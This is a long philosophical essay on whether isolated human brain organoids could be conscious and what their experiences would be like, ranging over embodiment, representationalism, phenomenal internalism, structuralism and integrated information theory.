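The reading example suggests that years of practice matter because of the changes they leave in the brain. If surgeons could wire an adult's brain exactly like a practised reader's, she would presumably be able to read the first page she saw. Croxford and Bayne's evidence about development supports the same view of consciousness. On this view, the embodiment constraint is a prediction about what isolated tissue will grow into, and better laboratory methods could prove it wrong. Croxford and Bayne point out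 that even when researchers use chemical signals to guide an organoid's growth, they do so much more coarsely than a body would. This is true of current methods, but it doesn't show that no method could succeed.

Every known conscious system has had a body and senses, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each has also had animal ancestors and a brain far more organised than any organoid, so the pattern alone can't show which of these features is necessary for consciousness. Evidence about how experience shapes the brain helps, but it mostly concerns particular abilities. Childhood cataracts, for example, can cause lasting difficulty in seeing shapes, but they don't make people unconscious. Croxford and Bayne conclude from the organoid's isolation that it is unlikely to share our kinds of conscious states, and that it is unlikely to be conscious at all. The evidence about development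 seems to support the first conclusion better than the second.

They also suggest that an organoid could contain only something like a visual cortex, because a real one arguably has to develop in an embodied brain. Someone who identifies visual experience with certain oscillations in the visual cortex would then have to say that an organoid can't have visual experience. But this conclusion seems to depend too much on what we call the tissue. If the tissue had the same structure and oscillated in the same way, an internalist would need a further reason to think that its past affected experience.

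### A use for internal states

Croxford and Bayne need only the weaker representationalism that Aydede accepts, on which experiences are representations, to support the representational constraint. Several scientific theories share this assumption. On global workspace theories, a representation becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as those for memory and decision-making. On higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents that state in a certain way. On either kind of theory, a system with no representations has nothing to be conscious of.

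Content externalism offers one argument that organoids have no contentful representations, but it won't persuade people who reject externalism. Croxford and Bayne prefer to start from what makes a physical state a representation. Seaweed on a beach might happen to form the shape of the word "dragon", but it isn't an instance of the word unless some system treats it as one. They conclude that a representation needs a consumer, something that uses it as a representation. They think it exceedingly unlikely that current organoids contain consumers, and they doubt that future ones could develop them without input from a body or an environment. They add that people who think experiences are representations should worry more about laptops and self-driving cars, which clearly do represent things.

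*What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) lists four notions of representation, and only one of them mentions a user. Neuroscientists, for instance, may call a pattern of activity a representation because it varies with something that interests them, such as the angle of a line an animal is looking at. But even without the requirement of a user, an organoid would have little to represent, because there is so little outside the tissue for its activity to vary with.

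The consumer of an internal state can be a group of neurons rather than a person or a muscle. In an ordinary brain, some groups of neurons use the states of others, and perhaps this could happen in an isolated network. It wouldn't be enough for one group to make another fire, since a falling domino knocks over the next without representing anything. But bursts of activity might regularly sweep through some cells in the isolated tissue. Nearby cells might begin to fire just before each burst, and others might respond to this warning by damping the burst down. If false warnings also weakened the connections that produced them, the warning would have a use and could be mistaken, so it seems it would be a simple representation.

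Croxford and Bayne allow for such a case, since they know of no reason to rule out organoids that acquire consumers. But the content would be very limited. The warning is about a burst in nearby cells, not a colour, a shape or an injured foot. Internal use also seems unable to settle what some activity represents. Suppose activity passing along a line of cells might stand for something moving left, something moving right or a rising tone. If it made an animal look left, this would favour the first interpretation. If other cells merely damp the activity or pass it on, all three still fit. A defender of specific experience could reply that use only has to make the states representations, and that the tissue's structure then determines what it is like to have them. That would give up the idea that use determines the content.

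Artificial networks meet the requirement more easily. The later layers of a network take the states of earlier layers as input, and training fits the later layers to use those states well. If engineers train a network on photographs and then seal it, this arrangement remains, so the states are usable even when the network is idle. In an untrained network, the later layers also receive input from the earlier ones, but training has not fitted them to use it.

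### Whether tissue can inherit content

A referee for Croxford and Bayne's paper suggested another way an organoid could have representations. The human cortex contains maps of the body, in which neighbouring patches mostly correspond to neighbouring body parts. When the patch for the left foot is active, it represents something about that foot. If an organoid grew a matching map, activity in the same patch might also represent a left foot, because the tissue derives from people in whom such activity does so. The representation would be false, since the organoid has no foot, but a false experience is still an experience. If the proposal worked, a system that had never had a body could have a specific bodily experience.

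Croxford and Bayne doubt that an organoid would grow a truly matching map. Genes direct a rough early version, but activity from the body has to refine it. Without that activity, Croxford and Bayne expect the tissue to lose connections the map needs. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, give an example of the body's contribution. Muscles twitch spontaneously during sleep, much as a human fetus moves in the womb, and feedback from the twitches helps to organise the cortex's map of the body. An organoid in a dish has no muscles to provide this feedback.

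Their more basic objection is that the proposal leaves out how the maps are used. A 3D-printed model of the maps could have exactly the right layout, but it wouldn't represent any part of a body unless something used it in the appropriate way.

The printed map shows that having the same layout isn't enough for representation, but the proposal also relies on descent. On evolutionary theories of content, descent can give a thing a function that it never performs. Heart muscle growing in a dish is arguably closer to a heart than a plastic model is, even though neither pumps blood. Living tissue copied from human cells might likewise inherit a function that a printed map would not.

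The requirement of use is still a problem for the proposal, because natural selection favoured these maps for what other parts of the brain did with them, such as guiding movement. An organoid that grew only the map would lack those parts. A defender of inherited content would therefore have to show that the organoid had also grown parts suited to using the map, even if they had never guided anything.

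### Views that escape both constraints

Croxford and Bayne accept that some theories leave organoid consciousness open. Substance dualists, who think the mind is non-physical, have no reason to accept the embodiment constraint. Nor do supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. Neither view makes consciousness depend on representation. The same is true of quantum theories of consciousness and of Russellian monism, which attributes experience, or a precursor of it, to the basic constituents of matter. The identity theory also avoids the representational constraint, but Croxford and Bayne think its supporters should accept the embodiment constraint.

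Croxford and Bayne reply that several of these views allow consciousness almost anywhere. Someone who wanted to protect organoids in case one of the views is true might have to protect thermostats and quarks as well. This has some force as an argument about research policy, but it gives no reason to think the views are false. They also limit their conclusions to isolated organoids. An organoid implanted in an animal or connected to a robot may satisfy both constraints.

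### Experience as an interaction

Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, make the stronger claim that a disembodied brain wouldn't experience anything, even if it went through exactly the same states as an embodied brain. As enactivists, they regard consciousness as something a whole living body does as it regulates itself and deals with its surroundings. They compare it to digestion. A stomach outside the body wouldn't be digesting, even if it went through the same internal states as a stomach inside one. On this view, a perfect internal structure could not make up for an organoid's lack of a body.

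Thompson and Cosmelli consider what engineers would have to build to keep a brain in a vat and have a computer send it exactly the signals that its body used to send. Active neurons need more blood, so the supply must respond to the brain's activity from moment to moment. The brain also helps to regulate the glucose in its own blood supply by controlling the release of hormones elsewhere in the body. And the machine would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to move its eyes. They argue that a vat that could do all this would be a new body, and that the brain would be part of an agent in a world.

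Even part of this task is demanding, as an experiment with a machine called BrainEx shows. Long and Resnik describe how researchers waited four hours after pigs had been slaughtered, then used the machine's pumps, filters and gas mixers to circulate a blood substitute through the brains for six hours. This restored some of the cells' metabolism and the blood vessels' responses. The brains never showed the kind of global activity that goes with consciousness, but the researchers had taken precautions to prevent it, so the experiment can't show whether a brain on such a machine could be conscious.

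The argument seems to fit organoids less well, since their neurons grow and fire without any equipment resembling a surrogate body. An enactivist can reply that this is the wrong kind of activity, but must then explain why, with some reason beyond the difficulty of keeping a whole adult brain working.

The argument about the vat also does not establish the comparison with digestion. Thompson and Cosmelli argue that nobody can explain consciousness by looking at the brain alone, because brain and body depend on each other so closely. But they admit that brain states could still determine what an experience is like. Perhaps two brains in exactly the same state must have the same experience, even if no brain could reach that state without a body. To conclude that a disembodied brain would experience nothing, they also need the premise that consciousness is a process of the whole organism, in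 which perceiving is an interaction with the world.

Ned Block rejects this premise. He thinks the body affects experience only by affecting the brain, which makes it a cause of experience rather than a constituent. Prinz (2006) takes the same position on the link between vision and action. Cosmelli and Thompson object that there is no clear way to separate causes from constituents when brain and body interact so closely. This objection is reasonable, but it also weakens their own position, because if the two can't be clearly separated, nobody can be confident that the body is a constituent.

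Croxford and Bayne also doubt that experience is like digestion, which can't happen without food. Seeing a mug requires a mug, but hallucinating one doesn't. If experiences are representations, they may be more like maps, which can show roads that were never built.

Dreams and mental images are an obvious difficulty for the view that experience is an interaction. Revonsuo (2002), in *Dreaming and the place of consciousness in nature*, makes this objection to the related sensorimotor theory, which holds that the character of an experience depends on how sensory input changes as a person moves. In REM sleep, the brain regularly produces visual scenes in which the dreamer seems to be present in a world, although the sleeper isn't exploring one.

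O'Regan and Block debate the same problem in *Discussion of J. Kevin O'Regan's "Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell"* (2012). Block points out that people can still have visual images after losing their eyes or their motor cortex. In his own dreams, turning his head is as likely to reveal a new object as another side of the same one, so the rules that connect movement with waking perception don't hold. O'Regan, who defends the sensorimotor theory, replies that brain activity in dreams and imagery can closely resemble the activity of real seeing, so the person has an experience like seeing until some action reveals that the usual rules have failed. This reply concedes a great deal, because if brain activity can produce the experience until the person acts, it is unclear why a brain that never acts couldn't go on having it.

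The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* describes other replies. Alva Noë suggests that dreams are less detailed and stable than waking perception because dreamers aren't interacting with an environment. But an unstable dream of a red door is still an experience with content. Jennifer Windt denies that dreams are cut off from the body and describes them as weakly embodied. This is a better defence because it means ordinary dreams don't show what a completely disembodied brain could experience, but such a brain might still experience something.

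Another objection to organoid consciousness is that only the whole person is conscious, not the brain or a piece of it. In an interview with Undark (2025), Matthew Owen, who has written about this view with colleagues, accepted a summary of it that rules out conscious organoids because they are only parts. But an organoid in a dish isn't part of any person, so someone who holds this view would still have to explain why the organoid isn't a very simple subject in its own right.

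### The case against dismissing organoids

*Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* argues that sceptics bear the burden of explaining why consciousness would remain absent while other brain functions appear. Heart organoids begin to beat by themselves once they are mature enough. Brain organoids also organise themselves, and their cells follow the genetic programme that leads to consciousness in a growing child. The paper adds that scientists doubted that human brain development could take place outside an embryo until organoids showed that it could.

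The paper also disputes the claim that complex brain networks need sensory input, because organoids already show spontaneous activity and the beginnings of such networks. Some organoids contain markers of the prefrontal cortex and the occipital lobe, though these are scattered and not arranged in the normal layers. In some, gene activity resembles that of a fetal brain at up to 24 weeks. Between 24 and 28 weeks, a fetus forms the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that some researchers think make conscious pain possible.

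The comparison with the heart is helpful, but a heart both beats and pumps blood, and a heart organoid can beat in a dish without moving any blood around a body. Consciousness could be like beating, in which case the right tissue may be able to produce it alone, or like pumping, in which case the tissue needs something outside itself to work on. We can't tell which by appealing to natural development, especially as the genetic programme normally runs in an embryo, where the brain receives signals from other organs.

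The disagreement about the burden of proof is also smaller than it seems. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* mainly argues against claims that organoid consciousness is impossible or biologically unfounded. Croxford and Bayne allow that future research could show organoids to have properties sufficient for consciousness, and deny only that there is reason to take the possibility seriously now.

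The two papers differ more sharply over global workspace theory. *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* treats the spread of signals across an organoid's networks as a step towards meeting the theory's requirements. Croxford and Bayne count the theory among those that require representations. If they are right, a signal that represents nothing doesn't become conscious just by reaching more cells. The 2025 paper itself allows that mature networks might be "empty houses" that work like the networks of a conscious brain but have no experiences.

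The paper's argument covers only organoids with several kinds of brain region, and it leaves largely open what their experience would be like. Even if natural development made such an organoid conscious, it wouldn't follow that the organoid experienced a colour rather than a sound. That would depend on whether the structure that grows from the same genetic programme also determines which experience goes with which activity.

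## Theories on which internal structure fixes experience

Phenomenal internalists hold that exact internal duplicates have the same experiences, so internal structure settles whether an experience is like seeing a colour or like hearing a sound. If they are right, isolation alone would not prevent an organoid from having an experience like that of seeing red. But no organoid duplicates anyone's brain, so to say what an organoid would experience, internalists also need an account of which structures go with which experiences. They also disagree about whether an experience whose character comes from inside the brain is thereby an experience of anything.

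### The floating man and the brain in a vat

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who suddenly comes into existence, fully grown and floating in the air. His eyes are covered, his limbs don't touch one another, and he feels nothing. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he exists, though he would know nothing about his body or anything outside it. He used the example to argue that the soul is not physical.

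The floating man has never been connected to a world, but Avicenna credits him only with awareness of himself, not with experiences of red or pain. Someone who thinks a mind needs a world can also deny that the man would be aware of anything.

The modern counterpart is a brain kept alive in a vat from its first moment. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz describes an extreme version, in which a brain forms by chance in an otherwise empty universe and for five minutes is in the same neural state as someone looking at a tomato. Like Swampman, it has no history, but it also has no eyes, muscles or surroundings. Internalists must say that it has the same experience as the person looking at the tomato.

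Hilary Putnam's 1981 argument about brains in vats may seem to count against this. He imagined a brain in a vat that has always received its signals from a computer. Putnam argued that the brain's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, because neither the brain nor anyone it learned the word from has ever had contact with a tree. At most, the word refers to whatever in the computer produces the brain's tree-like experiences. The same goes for "vat", so the brain can't think that it is in a vat.

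Putnam's conclusion is about what words and thoughts refer to. It leaves open what the brain's sensations are like, though his story assumes they are like ours. Horgan and Tienson (2002) accept that some meaning depends on the outside world, but point out that this doesn't mean all of it does. They compare your thoughts about Bill Clinton with those of a disembodied duplicate, whose thoughts are about nobody even though it seems to the duplicate that it is thinking about a man. On their view, referring to something requires a relation to it, but having a thought that seems to refer doesn't. A brain could therefore fail to refer to tomatoes and still have an experience as of something red and round.

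The vat story doesn't prove that an isolated brain could have experiences. A follower of Dretske will say that the brain feels nothing and that our inclination to disagree is a prejudice. Loar (2003), in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, concedes that even if we seem to imagine an isolated brain's directed states, this doesn't show that there could be any. Pautz, an internalist, also thinks intuitions about vats are too controversial to refute externalism.

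The vat-brain is also a better candidate for experience than an organoid. According to Pautz, no internalist of the kind he discusses thinks that a patch of visual cortex in a bottle would see red, because the experience requires a larger neural state. Ned Block tentatively suggests that this state includes a loop in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and perhaps connections between the cortex, the thalamus and the upper brain stem. So under internalism, an organoid doesn't need eyes, muscles or a past to have experiences, but it may still lack the necessary parts of the brain.

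A never-connected system might have experiences other than sensations, such as thoughts. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that a "pure thinker" with no senses at all is possible in principle, though what it could think would be significantly limited. It might do logic and mathematics, reflect on itself and form hypotheses about an external world, but it could not fully understand what redness is. Chalmers is arguing against a tradition that includes Aristotle, who held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume, who derived all simple ideas from impressions.

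If Chalmers is right, a system could have thoughts with specific content without experiencing any colour, shape or pain. But such a system would need whatever organisation makes reasoning possible, and nothing about a clump of firing neurons suggests that it is doing arithmetic. For organoids, sensation seems more realistic than pure thought, and the disagreement among internalists matters more in that case.

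### Whether character brings content with it

Theories of phenomenal intentionality hold that the character of an experience gives it its content. Horgan and Tienson defend this by describing ordinary experience. A red pen looks red, but it also looks as if it is over there, on a table, in front of a chair. A pain feels as if it is in a particular part of the body, which is why people can feel pain in an amputated limb. They think this directedness belongs to the character of the experience, so no experience could have that character without the directedness.

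Suppose that a picture on your wall looks crooked. A brain in a vat whose mental life felt exactly like yours would also seem to see a crooked picture. It could even seem to the brain that it was measuring the frame with a level, or discovering that the picture was only a hologram. Horgan and Tienson conclude that each experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. The brain's experience has the same content as yours, although it is inaccurate.

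They add that the character of an experience doesn't depend on anything outside the brain. Objects affect experience only by stimulating the senses, and the senses do so only by sending impulses along nerves. If something else produced the same activity in the brain, the experience would be the same. This is a good reason to think that present surroundings aren't part of the experience. The argument is weaker against Dretske, who also accepts that a hallucination can be just like seeing something, and explains this by the brain state's history.

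If Horgan and Tienson are right, an organoid that had an experience with the character of seeing a red patch would thereby represent, falsely, that a red patch was there. But they require the creature to have a sufficiently rich network of actual and possible experiences, so a system whose only experience was a single flash might not qualify.

Other supporters of phenomenal intentionality claim less. According to *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (Papineau 2023), Loar, Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici keep the idea that experience points beyond itself, but are willing to give up the idea that its character alone determines what the world must be like for it to be accurate. On this version, the organoid's experience would seem to be of something, but what would make it accurate would depend partly on an environment, which the organoid lacks.

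Supporters also disagree about whether every experience has content. White (2023), in *A Structuralist Theory of Phenomenal Intentionality*, lists Mendelovici among those who identify the content of each experience with its character, so that even a plain sensation of red has content. White thinks an experience has content only if it seems to be an experience of something other than itself, and that this requires organisation. If someone's whole experience were a uniform, unchanging red, nothing in it would distinguish a red thing from the experience of red. The same would be true of a chaotic swarm of colours. In ordinary vision, by contrast, similar colours lie next to one another, edges form continuous lines, and what we feel in our hands changes with what we see. These regularities make experience seem to come from stable objects.

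White's conditions are useful for thinking about organoids because they don't refer to the outside world, so a complete hallucination could meet them. But much of the regularity White describes comes from brains that objects have stimulated for years, and he explains the relations that matter partly by the evolutionary pressures on our perceptual systems. Spontaneous activity in a dish seems more likely to produce a uniform or chaotic experience, if it produces any. On White's view, the organoid would then be conscious of nothing in particular, while on Mendelovici's it would be conscious of something very simple.

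Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, extends the approach to thinking, arguing that thinking is a kind of experience and that the character of this experience, or what it is like, determines what we think. A never-connected system could then have any thought whose distinctive character it could produce. But Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, see reason to doubt that character determines any non-perceptual content. They also argue that Horgan and Tienson don't show that character and content vary together as their theory requires.

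Even if Pitt is right about thought, we can't use his theory to work out what an organoid thinks. He recommends studying experience from the first-person perspective and remaining agnostic about how it relates to the brain. That may be a sensible way to study our own minds, but we have no first-person reports from an organoid, so we need to know how its tissue relates to experience.

Like other forms of representationalism, narrow representationalism holds that the character of an experience consists in what it represents, so it explains the character by the representation rather than the reverse. It is "narrow" because it holds that the state of the brain alone settles what the experience represents. Pautz's *An Argument Against Papineau's Qualitative View of Sensory Experience* uses the example of experiencing an orange moving to the right. On this view, to have the experience is for it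 to seem to you that something orange and round is moving to the right. A certain neural state is enough to make it seem so, even in a brain that has never encountered anything round.

It is hard to explain how the brain's internal state could connect it to roundness. Roundness is a property of things outside the brain, and the neurons involved aren't arranged in a moving circle. Pautz considers the usual ways of connecting a brain to a property. The brain that formed by chance has never detected roundness and isn't disposed to reach for round things. As with an organoid's cells, what its state would respond to depends on what someone connected it to. Because the brain belongs to no species, nothing makes one set of connections the right one.

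An internalist could offer a long list that pairs one neural state with roundness, another with squareness, and so on, without identifying anything the pairings have in common. Pautz objects that many such lists would give the same results for every human but different results for an alien brain, and that our use of the word "aware" would not determine which list is correct. It would then be indeterminate whether the alien was aware of shapes or of something quite unlike shapes, which Pautz finds absurd. He concludes that representing something in experience is a basic relation that no physical relation can replace, although brain states still give rise to it.

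An organoid is in much the same position as Pautz's alien. If Pautz is right, there is a fact about what the organoid experiences, because brain states fix such facts in every case. But his theory makes that fact very hard to discover. We have no general rule for inferring the contents of experience from neurons, and all the known pairings come from people. Someone who finds such a basic relation between neurons and contents mysterious may prefer to accept that what the organoid experiences is indeterminate.

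Chalmers thinks the colours and shapes we seem to see may not exist anywhere in the physical world, because physics describes surfaces and space so differently. Pautz notes that if this is correct, nobody came to represent roundness as we see it by interacting with it. People with eyes and the vat-brain would then need the same explanation of how they represent it. A drawback of Chalmers's view is that it implies our ordinary experience of the world is never completely accurate.

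### Character without content

In *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience* (2021), David Papineau rejects the assumption that the previous views share. He thinks a sensory experience is an intrinsic state of a person, and that what it represents is not part of its nature. He compares experiences to sentences such as "Elvis once visited Paris", whose marks could have meant something else or nothing. In his view, our experiences represent things because they vary with conditions around us and guide our behaviour appropriately.

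This splits the question about never-connected systems into what their experience is like and what it represents. An organoid's experience could feel exactly like seeing a red patch without representing red or anything else. It might come to represent something if someone connected the tissue to a camera and a robot arm, and it need not feel any different afterwards. If the organoid's ancestry counts, natural selection might also provide the relation to the world that representation requires.

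Unlike White, Papineau thinks structure doesn't help experience represent a world. He agrees that experience contains stable clusters of qualities that behave rather like objects, but thinks this shows only how parts of the experience relate to one another. Just as a film can have a coherent plot without being about real events, an organoid's experience could be as orderly as ours without representing anything outside it.

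Mendelovici challenges Papineau's account of representation with the case of a brain in a vat connected to a computer. On his account, the brain's experience of a yellow ball may be accurate, because it varies with something in the computer. Yet the brain surely seems mistaken about its situation. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau (2023) admits that he shares this intuition, but he can't make sense of an experience that represents the world by its character alone. An organoid without any input is a harder case for Mendelovici. We readily describe the brain in the vat as mistaken because we imagine it with our own beliefs, but an organoid may have none.

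Pautz objects that Papineau leaves space out of visual experience. Nobody could explain what a Japanese flag is without mentioning something round, and Pautz thinks the same is true of the experience of the orange. Papineau, however, defines the experience entirely by intrinsic properties, which on a physicalist version are patterns of firing neurons. Pautz rejects the suggestion that we think roundness belongs to the experience only because round things cause it. If objects of various shapes regularly caused headaches, he argues, we wouldn't be tempted to think that those shapes were part of what a headache is.

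Papineau accepts that his view conflicts with common sense, but doubts that common sense is reliable here. If a box looks further away than an orange, it is odd to say that the box part of your experience is further away from you than the orange part. This counts against the idea that experiences are themselves laid out in space. As Papineau recognises, Pautz claims only that experiences represent things as laid out in space, and the example does not count against that claim.

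Pautz's objection is strong for vision but weaker for some other experiences. It is hard to imagine an experience exactly like seeing an orange in which nothing seems round, but easier to imagine a dull ache or a feeling of dread that represents nothing. If an organoid has any experience, it may well be of this less spatial kind, which would make Papineau's view easier to accept.

### The evidence from colour and smell

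The best evidence for internalism comes from ordinary perception. Blue looks more like purple than like green. On the externalist theories of Dretske and Tye, this similarity should come from the properties the experiences represent, which are ways surfaces reflect light. But Pautz points out that the reflectances of blue things are, if anything, more like those of green things than those of purple things.

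Brain activity fits experience much better than the physical properties of stimuli do. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger found that similar colours produce similar patterns of activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex. When they arranged the patterns by similarity, the patterns formed a circle like the hue circle. Other researchers have found that patterns in the olfactory system match the similarities people report among smells, while the chemical properties of the odours match them poorly. Studies of taste support the same conclusion. Perceived loudness also grows more slowly than the physical intensity of a sound.

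Pautz stresses that the match with the brain would not be enough without the mismatch with the world, since externalists also expect different experiences to go with different brain states. Together, the match and the mismatch suggest that the brain, rather than the surface or the chemical, explains how the experiences resemble one another.

Externalists have several replies. *In Defense of the Armchair* defends naive realism, the view that seeing something is a direct relation to the thing itself. Naive realists already hold that colours are real, irreducible properties of objects. If so, similarities among colours needn't match similarities among reflectances. In *No problem*, Hilbert and Klein defend against Pautz the kind of theory that Dretske and Tye hold, although they don't believe it themselves. An externalist could also look for a more complicated physical property that does match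 how colours look.

Even if Pautz's argument succeeds, its evidence comes from people who have seen colours and smelled things all their lives. It supports the claim that the brain's organisation shapes the similarities among their experiences, but it can't show that tissue with the same organisation and no past would have those experiences at all. Pautz also extends his conclusion from colours and smells to shapes on grounds of simplicity, and an externalist could accept the conclusion about colours and smells but resist the extension. The studies' findings are also compatible with Aydede's compromise, on which a system's function makes its states experiences of colour and its internal structure determines which colour.

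### A ring of six states

Structuralists take the idea behind this evidence further by defining an experience by its place in a quality space, the pattern of similarities and differences among possible experiences. Orange, for instance, is what lies between red and yellow. Austen Clark developed such an account of sensory qualities in the 1990s, and Holger Lyre has more recently proposed one in which relations in the brain mirror relations among experiences. Integrated information theory also identifies an experience with a structure, but one made of causal relations rather than similarities.

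Structuralism is attractive for never-connected systems because a quality space is inside the system. If that space determines what the experiences are, identifying them doesn't require knowing what the system has encountered. Researchers might even be able to read the experiences from the system's wiring, as some have tried to do with artificial networks.

Suppose an organoid has six states that form a ring. Each state is one step from its two neighbours, two steps from the next pair and three steps from the state opposite. The number of steps between two states might measure how much their patterns of activity differ.

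Suppose an observer wants to match six colour names to the states and knows only the distances. There are 720 possible matchings, and suppose one is correct. State 1 could take any of the six places on the colour circle. State 2 has to go next to it, on either side. After that, only one place fits each remaining state, so 6 × 2 = 12 labellings preserve every distance. Six of them rotate the ring, including the rotation that moves nothing, and six reflect it. The observer can tell that states 1 and 4 are opposites, but not whether state 1 is red.

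Real quality spaces are less regular, so fewer labellings fit them. Suppose the gap between states 1 and 2 is twice as wide as before. Rotating the ring would now put the wide gap in the wrong place, so only two labellings remain, the original and the reflection that swaps states 1 and 2. If the gap between states 2 and 3 is also three times as wide as the remaining gaps, the reflection would put the triple gap where a single one should be, which leaves only the original labelling.

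Human colour vision is asymmetric. A vivid yellow is much lighter than a vivid blue, so a person whose yellows and blues were swapped would probably judge some similarities differently from other people. If the asymmetries are large enough, structure can determine which state goes with which colour.

But the observer assumed from the start that the ring was a ring of colours. The original, regular ring fits other senses equally well:

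| State | Hue | Compass direction | Musical note, ignoring octaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 0° (north) | C |
| 2 | Yellow | 60° | D |
| 3 | Green | 120° | E |
| 4 | Cyan | 180° (south) | F sharp |
| 5 | Blue | 240° | G sharp |
| 6 | Magenta | 300° | A sharp |

The hues are evenly spaced on a computer's colour wheel, though not exactly in experience. Making the ring irregular doesn't exclude the other columns. Six directions at 0°, 80°, 200°, 240°, 280° and 320° have the same pattern of gaps as the irregular ring, and so do six suitable notes in an octave divided into nine equal parts. Because of the asymmetries, the structure can be mapped onto itself in only one way, but it doesn't follow that only one kind of experience has that structure.

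Pain raises the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose a system's states form a line from weak to strong. The line could represent increasing pain, loudness or warmth, and anyone worried about an organoid's welfare would want to know which it is.

### Newman's objection

The ring requires a definite distance between any two states. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for such assumptions. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning we know only that its parts stand in some relations with a certain pattern. Newman replied that such knowledge would tell us almost nothing. In mathematics, any set of pairs counts as a relation, so a collection of things can have any pattern we like, provided there are enough of them.

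The same is true of experience. We can write any six distinguishable states of an organoid in a circle, in any order, and define two states as similar if they are neighbours on the page. By this definition the organoid has a ring of hues, and so do six pebbles. If structuralism required only that some relation with the right pattern exist, nearly everything would have nearly every experience.

Structuralists can answer by restricting which relations count. Lyre proposes counting only spatial and temporal relations among events in the brain, which excludes an arbitrary list on paper. The ring in V4 meets this restriction because Brouwer and Heeger measured how similar the patterns of activity were and didn't choose the order themselves.

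This answer deals with the pebbles, but a piece of tissue has many real physical relations. Two states might be similar in which neurons fire but not in when they fire, so one measure of similarity might arrange the tissue's states in a ring and another in a line. With people, researchers can choose the measure that best predicts which colours people find similar, but they can't do this with an organoid, which makes no such judgments. It might help to count only differences that other parts of the tissue respond to, though this would bring back something like Croxford and Bayne's requirement that a representation have a user.

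Restricting the relations also doesn't settle whether a genuine ring is one of hues or of notes. Structuralists can reply that the example leaves out most of the structure. Colours differ in lightness and saturation as well as hue, notes belong to a series that rises through many octaves, and directions are connected with turning the head. A ring embedded in one of these larger structures might fit only one sense. Aydede similarly requires a sensory state to belong to a system whose states differ along many dimensions and which is connected to beliefs and desires.

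This reply is fairly convincing for a whole human brain. A duplicate of your brain in a vat would have all of your quality spaces and the connections between them, so a structuralist could say that it experienced red just as you do. But an organoid with a few crude patterns of activity has much less structure to distinguish one sense from another. The more structure the reply requires, the more an organoid has to resemble a brain that grew up in a body for the reply to apply to it.

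A bolder structuralist can deny that anything is missing. Perhaps "hue" and "note" only name places in our own larger structures. On this view, if two systems match in every structural respect, there is no further fact about whether one sees what the other hears. The organoid's experience would be definite, but our words for experiences would not describe it.

This is consistent but hard to believe about the regular ring. All six places in it are exactly alike, so a structuralist can say that the states differ from one another but not what any of them is like by itself. Nobody finds this strange about points on a circle. But most of us think that red has some quality apart from its relations to other colours, and that pain would still hurt if it were the only thing anyone ever felt. Structuralists have to explain this conviction as a mistake.

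The remaining option is that something outside the structure determines which sense it belongs to. On Aydede's view, a ring would be a ring of colours if its function were to indicate colours. An organoid might inherit that function, while an untrained network with an identical ring would lack it. The two might then differ in experience despite their matching structures, so accepting this option would mean giving up internalism.

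### Awareness without content

If nothing determines whether an organoid's experience is of a colour, a note or a pain, the organoid might still be conscious without being conscious of anything in particular. Thomas Metzinger's 2024 book *The Elephant and the Blind* draws on more than 500 reports from meditators in 57 countries, some of whom describe such a state, in which they were awake and aware but had no thoughts, sensations or sense of self. Metzinger calls the simplest state of this kind "minimal phenomenal experience" and proposes it as a starting point for explaining consciousness in general.

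White and Papineau could both accept experience without content. Someone who identifies the content of each experience with its character could not, and would have to find some subtle content in experiences of pure awareness. Metzinger hypothesizes that such an experience is the brain's representation of its own alertness, the basic readiness that distinguishes being awake from being asleep. If so, the experience represents something about the brain but nothing about the outside world.

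The reports are a better guide to what meditators experience than to what an organoid might. A meditator has to remember the state afterwards and describe it, and she may have forgotten some faint sensation or learned from a tradition what to expect. She also reaches the state by quietening a mind already full of content, so her report, like a white dream, can't show that a system could begin in that state.

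Metzinger's hypothesis nevertheless suggests that one kind of content requires no contact with a world. A system could represent its own level of activity without eyes, a body or a past. For example, one group of neurons might signal to another that a burst of activity is approaching. In people, though, alertness depends on networks that run from the brain stem to the cortex. A piece of cortical tissue grown on its own has no brain stem, so it may have no alertness of this kind to represent.

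## What integrated information theory says about a disconnected system

Integrated information theory offers a general method for working out what an unfamiliar system would experience, which most internalists lack. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004, and he and his colleagues have revised it several times since. They identify an experience with a structure that one could, in principle, compute from how a system's parts affect one another.

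Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, sum up the idea as "the feeling is the meaning". They hold that an experience's meaning to its subject is just how it feels, and that the system's internal structure determines both. The theory is therefore an unusually explicit form of phenomenal internalism. It implies that an organoid with the right causal organisation would have an experience with a definite character, whatever its past.

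### From a system to a structure

The theory starts from features that its supporters think every experience must have. An experience exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, definite in its limits and internally structured. Supporters call these features axioms, and they look for a physical counterpart to each in the way a system's current state constrains its own previous and next states. The calculation has three steps:

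1. Find the set of units that is hardest to divide. For each candidate set, calculate how much the state of the whole constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts would do separately. The cut that makes the least difference gives the set its score. A set has an experience only if it scores higher than every other set that overlaps it.
2. Go through the subsets of units within the winning set. For each one, find the units whose previous state and next state it constrains most irreducibly. A subset with both a cause and an effect of this kind forms a "distinction".
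3. Find where the causes and effects of different distinctions fall on the same units and agree about their state. Each such overlap is a "relation".

The distinctions and relations together make up the system's cause-effect structure. According to the theory, the form of this structure is the quality of the experience, and the sum of the values of the structure's parts, written Φ (phi), is its quantity.

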